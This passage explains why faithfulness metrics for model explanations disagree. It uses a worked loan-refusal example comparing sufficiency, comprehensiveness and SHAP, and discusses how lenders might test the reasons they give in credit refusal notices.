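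Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (November 2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts are to be expected, because an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim about the model, and a list of scores doesn't specify one. They describe each test by the inputs it compares, what it counts as a good result, and how it combines the results. They prove that three common tests, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can each rank the same pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

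A made-up loan refusal shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. The model adds 0.6 to the refusal score if an applicant has missed payments, high debt or both, and another 0.3 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the stated reason is kept, so a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the stated reason is removed, so a larger fall is better.

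| Stated reason | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.3 | 0 |
| Short credit history | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency ranks missed payments highest because they account for most of the model's score on their own. Comprehensiveness ranks the short credit history highest because removing the missed payments doesn't change the score while the high debt remains. SHAP gives all three features an attribution of 0.3 when the baseline is an applicant with none of these problems.

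Sufficiency ranks single features by their pure effect, which excludes interactions, while comprehensiveness ranks them by their full effect, which includes interactions. The two tests can therefore disagree for the same reason attribution methods do. On an additive model, which has no interactions, both tests would rank the same feature first if they used the same rule for removing features.

A lender still has to choose how to test its explanations. In the United States, creditors that refuse an application must state the principal reasons, and official guidance requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and giving the factors with the largest Shapley values as the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure always selects the reasons that score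 highest on one version of faithfulness correlation, so a lender that used that version to check the procedure would always get a favourable result.

Official guidance gives two examples of suitable comparisons, one with the average of all applicants and the other with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score, but it doesn't settle which to use. Refusal notices are meant to discourage discrimination, by making lenders disclose the basis of their decisions, and to help applicants improve. For the first purpose, a test should check whether the stated factors caused the refusal. For the second, it should change those factors by amounts the applicant could achieve and run the model again.
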